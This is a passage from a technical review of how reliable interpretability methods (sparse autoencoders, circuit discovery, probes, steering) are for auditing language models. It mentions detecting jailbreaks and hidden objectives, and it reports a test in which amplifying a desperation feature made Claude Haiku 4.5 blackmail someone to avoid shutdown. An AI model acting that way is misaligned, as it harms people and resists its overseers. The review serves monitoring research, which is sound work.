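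People also choose the prompts and output tokens, decide how heavily to prune the graph and, in Arora and colleagues' system, set the number of groups. For an audit, they would then have to judge whether the resulting account answers the safety question. Swap tests help most when a label implies a definite prediction, as "California" does on a question about capitals. With a label such as "concern for the user", someone must first specify what the model should do differently without it.

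## Whether results survive controls, repeats and changed settings

A second team that repeats an audit should reach the same finding. The finding should also depend on what the model has learned. If a tool scores just as well on a model with random weights, the score is little evidence about the trained model. Researchers have tested interpretability tools on synthetic data with known features, compared them with random baselines, and repeated runs with one setting changed.

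### Synthetic data with known features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so nobody can measure what share of them a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations whose true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. Each SAE had 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, matching how the activations were built.

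In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. It was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation.

Reconstruction can be this good because, with these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity. An SAE that finds only those features can reconstruct much of the data. The SAEs missed almost all the rare features, much as Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries lacked features for rarely mentioned chemical elements.

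Rarity is not the whole explanation. In the simpler version, where every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three SAEs recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. One of these, a BatchTopK SAE, closely matched only three of the 3,200 features. It differs from the TopK SAE only in that it limits the number of active features across a batch of activations instead of for each activation.

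These artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike real concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations and hierarchies and found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature quality. They regard synthetic data as a minimum test. An SAE that fails on data that really are sums of sparse directions is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where that structure is only a hypothesis.

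### Partly random dictionaries

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues could not count true features. They tested the usual quality scores instead, by checking whether the scores drop when part of the SAE is random. Using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, in which the feature directions keep their random starting values;
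- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, mostly with 160 active features. In the editing test, researchers change features so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

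| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU SAE) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK SAE) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Automatic labels for the soft-frozen features were also nearly as accurate as those for fully trained ones, at 0.88 against 0.90.

The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which is far from fully random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, and the encoder trains freely. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on both tests in the table. They came close on another test, which measures how well the best single feature separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. With 225 active features, the frozen decoder scored 0.70,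 the same as the fully trained SAE. The dictionary had 73,728 features, so some were likely to fit a given concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. A developer that reports its dictionary has well-labelled features and supports edits should also report how a partly random dictionary scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes both SAEs with random or shuffled parts and a "perfect oracle" that contains the true features of a synthetic data set. A score is informative only if it clearly separates the oracle from the SAEs with random or shuffled parts.

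### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They copied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the originals and the copies. Another language model described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge which marked tokens had really activated the feature.

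In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

One possible explanation is that a random network still gives each word its own consistent starting activation and passes on a scrambled version of it. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to one word, which is easy to describe. The random models' features did tend to be active on only one or a few different tokens. Features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers only in the trained models.

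The experiment therefore shows that a high labelling score is poor evidence that a model has learned something, but not that the features found in trained models are artefacts. A random model could probably have produced a feature labelled "the word 'bank'". A feature that responds to threats in many different wordings would be much harder to explain as the product of a random model.

Repeating the SAE training separates trained models from random ones better. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs several times on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. A large share of the trained model's features reappeared in nearly every run, but few of the random copy's did, even though descriptions of the random copy's features could still score highly.

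### Two runs that differ only in their random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

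They matched the features in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They did this once using the directions the features write and once using the weights they read with. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

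Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor with only that other dictionary might never learn that the citation feature existed. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unshared features slowly. Even with nine, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

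Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the features that fail to reappear matter. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This standard is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, and the model is different. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

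Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

The result is reassuring about most ordinary text but less so for an audit, because a rarely active feature has little effect on an average even if it matters greatly when active.

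Unstable features also have more in common across runs than one-to-one matching suggests. Together they occupy much the same region of activation space in each run, but each run divides that region into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic features confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but individual features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, a second auditor could hope to confirm the region but not the individual features.

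Some settings make SAEs more repeatable, but they worsen reconstruction or require more training. On the same GPT-2 layer, a ReLU SAE with 62 active features had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained several SAEs, pooled their features, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. This improved stability with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

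### Dictionaries of different sizes

Repeating a run with the same settings doesn't show whether those settings were right. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. If SAEs converged on such units, there would be a natural choice of dictionary size.

To test whether the feature dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were complete, researchers inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature added information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary already contained that information and was now counting it twice. In SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features, and in two for Gemma 2 2B, some features lowered the error and others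 raised it, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

Some features in the larger dictionaries combined simpler ones, which was a different problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even though it has no feature for "square".

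Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. The count in an audit statement such as "the model has 40 features related to deception" therefore depends as much on the SAE as on the model.

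### Features that split and features with gaps

When a concept splits among several features, an investigator who finds them all can usually combine them. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive in certain cases because a more specific feature has taken over its role. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that a model represents the word "short" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Suppose also that "sun" has only the "starts with S" direction. Two dictionaries can copy both words exactly:

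| | Features active on "sun" | Features active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" feature points along the word's own direction | "starts with S" at 1 | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 |
| "Short" feature points midway between the two directions | "starts with S" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it has the same reconstruction error and a lower penalty. Its "starts with S" feature activates on "sun" but not on "short".

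Chanin and colleagues found this case in a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", which the model could spell correctly. Instead, a feature for the word "short" was active. This feature pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the general feature usually was, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of it that did not point towards "starts with S" had no significant effect.

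"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Retraining with new seeds would not necessarily expose it, because the sparsity penalty encourages absorption in every run.

An auditor can easily check a word's first letter, but not whether a model is being deceptive. A "deception" feature might be active on most lies but inactive on one kind that has its own feature. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would mistake lies of that kind for honest statements.

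### The amount and choice of training data

The text used to train an SAE matters as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts, but the features were not. These are the shares of features that matched the reference for Gemma-2-2B, by a test much like Paulo and Belrose's:

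| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

SAEs trained on the same data also differ when their seeds differ, so a full match would be too much to expect. But the steady rise shows that SAEs achieve good reconstruction well before their features become repeatable.

The choice of training activations also changes the result. The same paper compared a random sample of activations with one chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied sample gave features with better automatic labels in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. All the SAEs used text from one web collection, so the experiment does not show how an SAE trained on web pages would differ from one trained on, say, chatbot conversations.

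### Circuits that change with the data and the method

Researchers can also look for circuits among the model's own attention heads and MLPs instead of learned features. In a typical experiment on subject–verb agreement, they compare a prompt such as "The book on the table" with "The books on the table". They replace the value that one connection between two components carries on the first prompt with its value on the second, and measure how the model's preference for a singular verb changes. They average this effect over many pairs of prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects as the circuit. Testing every connection this way is slow, so most studies use faster approximations.

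Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how repeatable circuit discovery is. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. When the effect was estimated with a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Small differences in the choice of prompts can therefore change which connections are included in the circuit.

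One study measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. When the same set of prompts was resampled 100 times, the average overlap across three tasks and three models was 0.56, which for two circuits of 20 connections each means sharing about 14. Overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (about 0.79) and paraphrases (about 0.80). Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters, than in GPT-2 small.

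Changing the method could alter the results more than changing the data. In one test, a Llama model had to complete a range of years with a later year than the first. One set of choices for averaging the scores and replacing values produced a circuit of 28 connections, and another produced a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common. One circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 19% of prompts and the other on 20%, so an auditor would have no reason to prefer either based on error rate alone.

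Researchers also disagree about how to test a finished circuit. They usually disable, or ablate, everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. But they can set the disabled parts to zero, to their average value, to their value on another prompt, or to random noise, and they can disable whole components or single connections. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices and compares several well-known circuit studies. Each study differs from all the others in at least one choice, so their published scores may not measure the same thing.

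Some of this instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improved the approximation by tracking how each activation changes as the input moves in small steps from one prompt to the other. Circuits found from different samples of prompts then overlapped at least as much as with the standard method, and often more.

They also found that some alarming scores come from the metric. A standard measure of a circuit's error on one prompt is

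$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{change in the circuit's output}}{\text{change in the full model's output}}\,\right|$$

In an invented example, changing the prompt raises the full model's preference for a singular verb by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60. Dividing the gap of 0.20 by the full model's change gives an unfaithfulness of 0.25. On another prompt, the changes are 0.01 and 0.21. The gap is again 0.20, but dividing it by 0.01 gives an unfaithfulness of 20. Wu and colleagues saw scores of this size on real prompts and attribute them mainly to small denominators.

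Differences between phrasings were harder to remove. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the agreement prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases, but they averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase the agreement task, so the two results may not conflict. A circuit found by averaging over mixed templates can be stable even if no single template uses all of it.

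An intervention that works on one phrasing could fail on another. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Because users can phrase a request in countless ways, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task in current models.

### When several explanations fit

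If two methods give different circuits, one of them might be wrong, or the evidence might not be enough to choose between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of validity.

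They tested this on a tiny network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. These methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

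The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they found 536 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with the neurons' activations. That made more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

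They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on a network usually gives the strongest evidence for an explanation, but here it could not show which algorithm the network used.

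As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so these results do not show how many explanations would fit one. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate it.

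Theorists have worked out conditions under which only one set of SAE features is correct. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable if, among other things, each activation contains few of them and their directions are nearly perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be recovered uniquely in an extreme case where almost every activation contains a single feature. Real activations are probably far from that extreme, since SAEs for language models typically use dozens or hundreds of features per token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers poorly understand whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for uniqueness, and that the usual encoder may be too simple to find the unique solution even if it exists.

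Unstable results do not prove that an explanation is unidentifiable, because a small sample or a crude approximation can also cause them. More data or a better method will make the results converge in those cases, but not when several explanations fit equally well. Agreement between runs does not prove that an explanation is unique either, because the method may favour the same one of many valid explanations every time.

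### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to be useful. If it predicts what the model will do and what will happen when someone intervenes, it may not matter that another explanation does so too. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

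The reply works well for claims about specific interventions. In the Dallas example, a different transcoder might have divided "California" among other features, but the swap would still have changed the answer to "Sacramento". An auditor can report the effect of that intervention without deciding which set of features is correct.

Intervention results are less useful when the audit has to go beyond the interventions tested. Two explanations can fit the results on every tested prompt but lead to different predictions for the next one, as the failed attempt to encourage plural verbs shows. Similarly, if a developer says that it has found and removed the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour, another circuit may still be able to produce that behaviour. To check the developer's claim, the auditor would need to test the altered model on new prompts and with attacks designed to bring the behaviour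 back.

### What two auditors would have to report

Suppose two auditors study how the same model refuses harmful requests. One uses a TopK SAE with 16,000 features and the other a ReLU SAE with 65,000. They produce different lists of refusal features, though neither has necessarily made a mistake. For others to interpret the difference, each auditor would have to state the type, size and sparsity of the SAE, the layer, the training text, the number of tokens and the seed. For a circuit, they would also need to state the prompts and templates, the metric, how they averaged the scores and chose the cut-off, and what they replaced the disabled parts with.

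Each auditor would then have to show how much the result depends on those choices. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8, but the average in their own resampling experiment was lower. They also recommend varying the method and the strength of the intervention, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. For an SAE, the auditors could report how often each refusal feature reappears with new seeds, and what the same analysis finds in a model with random weights.

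The most useful comparison would test both auditors' predictions on the same new prompts, each phrased in several ways. Each auditor would write down in advance how much suppressing their features should reduce refusals, and the other would run the test on the original model. If both sets of predictions held, both auditors could sign a statement about the effects of those interventions on prompts of that kind, but neither could sign one saying that their features are the model's refusal mechanism.

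A disagreement about whether something exists would be easier to settle. If one auditor found a feature for concealing information from users and confirmed its effect by intervening, a second auditor's failure to find it would not count against the finding. The failure would show that the second auditor's method can miss such features, and the second auditor would have to note this beside every null result in the report.

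## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks

A feature dictionary that is incomplete and changes from run to run could still be worth using if it did some job better than the alternatives. In 2025, several groups tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against simpler methods on tasks such as spotting a harmful request or making a model write about a chosen topic. Researchers can score these tasks without knowing a model's true features.

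### Harmful requests under unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model, to detect harmful requests. They counted a request as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model complied.

An ordinary linear probe, which they call dense, uses every number in the activation. Their SAE probes applied the same formula to the activities $f_i$ of a small set $S$ of features, with at most 50 members:

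$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + b\Big)$$

The team expected the dense probe to do better on prompts like those in training, and the SAE probe to hold up better on unfamiliar ones. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included one of four jailbreaks. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a harmful text. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks such as repeating a text in capitals.

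The dense probe's AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 1.0 on the training data and at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

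The SAE's copy of the activation had also lost relevant information. On familiar prompts, a dense probe trained on the copy had an AUROC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activation, but on unfamiliar prompts the gap was 0.048. If a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a drop in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.951 reduces the share of harmful requests it catches from about 98% to about half, at a false-positive rate of 1%. An auditor who tested only on familiar prompts would have seen almost none of this drop.

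Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not stop it from relying on the accidental ones. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that the dense probe might otherwise have relied on.

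The team found the result disheartening but not enough reason to change direction. They were more worried that other groups had reported negative results with SAEs on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and that most of the clear successes involved simple concepts or contrived settings. They therefore cut back their basic research on SAEs but kept them as one tool among several. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

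### A test on 113 data sets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. Most of the results are for Gemma-2-9B, and the main ones also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers chose between methods using a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, picked the one that did best on validation examples, and recorded its AUROC on separate test examples. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. The change in test AUROC estimates the benefit of having SAE probes as an option. Choosing on validation examples also guards against false wins, since the best test score among many SAE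 probes can beat the baseline by chance.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no surprise, since an SAE discards some information and a dense probe with plenty of data has little need of help. The researchers therefore tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
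|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAEs | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAEs | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

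The last two conditions needed direct comparisons because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples, which would have made the rule unreliable.

In one failure under distribution shift, a feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature responded to the English words. An auditor who relied on the feature's label would have expected it to work in both languages.

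Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combine information from a whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the same effect on 60 of their data sets. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Letting the SAE probes use each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt raised this to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token, so the researchers gave them a way to use the whole prompt too:

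$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned list $q$ sets each token's weight $a_t$, and the learned list $v$ determines what the probe detects. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7% against this baseline.

Kantamneni and Engels later wrote that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the two researchers worked hard on a baseline. They also compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months and found that newer designs reconstruct activations better but show no statistically significant improvement in probing.

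These results are not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because the two studies share two authors and both rely mainly on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. A weakness specific to those SAEs would affect both studies.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison on steering, also used SAEs from Gemma Scope. It tested methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each test used 500 concepts from the automatic labels of the SAE's own features, so every concept nominally had a feature. A language model wrote example texts containing each concept. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

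One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, needs only labelled examples and subtraction:

$$v = \text{mean activation with the concept} - \text{mean activation without it}$$

An activation's dot product with $v$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and $v$ also serves as the steering direction.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method steered it toward the concept. A language model gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero.

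| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
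| Word counts, without any activations | 0.914 | not applicable |

A word counter supplies no direction to add to an activation, so it could be tested only on detection. It scored 0.914, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the feature that best matched each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that their results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling, which favours concepts tied to particular tokens. But better detection did not bring better steering, and the linear probe was among the worst methods at steering despite being one of the best detectors.

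### Which features change behaviour

Later work improved the SAEs' steering scores, mainly by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which influence what it writes. Few features score highly as both. Amplifying an input feature for the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" over and over, while amplifying an output feature for hair made it write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

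The test for output features is to amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the tokens it should promote become more likely. Keeping only features that passed a strict threshold gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. The higher scores are about level with LoRA at one layer, somewhat below it at the other, and well below prompting, which scored about 1.07 at both.

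The filter explains only part of this gain. Arad and colleagues' method already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it, so other differences in set-up must account for the rest. Filtering also removes concepts whose features steer badly, whereas the other methods were scored on every concept.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a similar gain from another selection method, which roughly doubled the average score for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.142 to 0.289. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several topics, these features steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. This shows that an SAE contains some features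 that steer well and that people can label correctly, but it may not have one for a concept an auditor picks in advance.

No method for selecting which SAE features to steer with has clearly proved best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve results, because some highly ranked features had little effect or the wrong one. *From Input to Output* (September 2026) reported a filter that did 30.5% better than Arad and colleagues' filter across different numbers of retained concepts, and 23.2% better than no filter. These figures imply that Arad and colleagues' filter did about 6% worse than no filter in this test, which used the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

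In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported a possible reason for these difficulties in *Circuits Updates*. They described two transcoder features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect on it. The results differed because the first feature was connected to later features for naming colours, and the second to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing the second did change the answer when they asked for the code for green.

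They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the tokens each feature promoted improved the score to 0.446, and adding the connected later features as well improved it to 0.355.

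The sample is small, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. Still, the first score is close to chance, even though people usually label a feature based on the texts that activate it most. An auditor who saw a feature labelled "deception" and a list of deceptive texts that activate it would have little idea whether suppressing the feature would make the model more honest.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

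*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs can be valuable for finding unknown concepts even if they lose every comparison on known ones. This is a good reply to most of these results, because in probing and steering the researcher supplies the concept at the start. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a detector directly, so an SAE has little to add. But an auditor might want to know what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might want to know what predicts an illness, without having a list of candidates. An SAE gives them thousands of features to look through.

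The teams that reported the negative results also found some evidence for this. While preparing their harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

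Kantamneni and colleagues found a more serious fault in CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature was active on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature SAE probe or logistic regression, both of which had been trained on the faulty labels.

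Simpler methods could find these faults too. When Kantamneni and Engels looked at where logistic regression disagreed with the CoLA labels, they found many of the same kinds of error. In another data set, an SAE feature showed that text written by AI was more likely to end in a full stop than text written by people. An ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text responded most to punctuation, which pointed to the same problem. The researchers still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because tools for browsing labelled features already existed. They also think their ordinary probes might have missed the second or third most important pattern in the data.

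Discoveries about models are more relevant to an audit than discoveries about data sets. Researchers studying why models invent facts came across SAE features that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with those features made the model either invent answers instead of admitting ignorance or claim not to know the answers to simple questions. SAEs have also helped investigators uncover hidden objectives that other researchers had trained into models.

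In 2026, Patel and colleagues searched 1,000 attribution graphs and found river features behind a sentence that did not mention water. Goel and colleagues used their method on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it generally refused to do. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one made the model blackmail when the researchers amplified it. They already suspected that desperation mattered, so the dictionary helped them locate a cause more than discover a new concept.

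Most of this evidence is a record of successes, with no count of the searches that found nothing. Few of the studies gave a second team the same time and a different tool, so SAEs' advantage in discovery is much less well measured than their disadvantage in detection. The discovery argument supports using SAEs to generate suspicions in an audit. The auditor can then check each suspicion by building a data set for it and using a probe, an intervention or a behavioural test.

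### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

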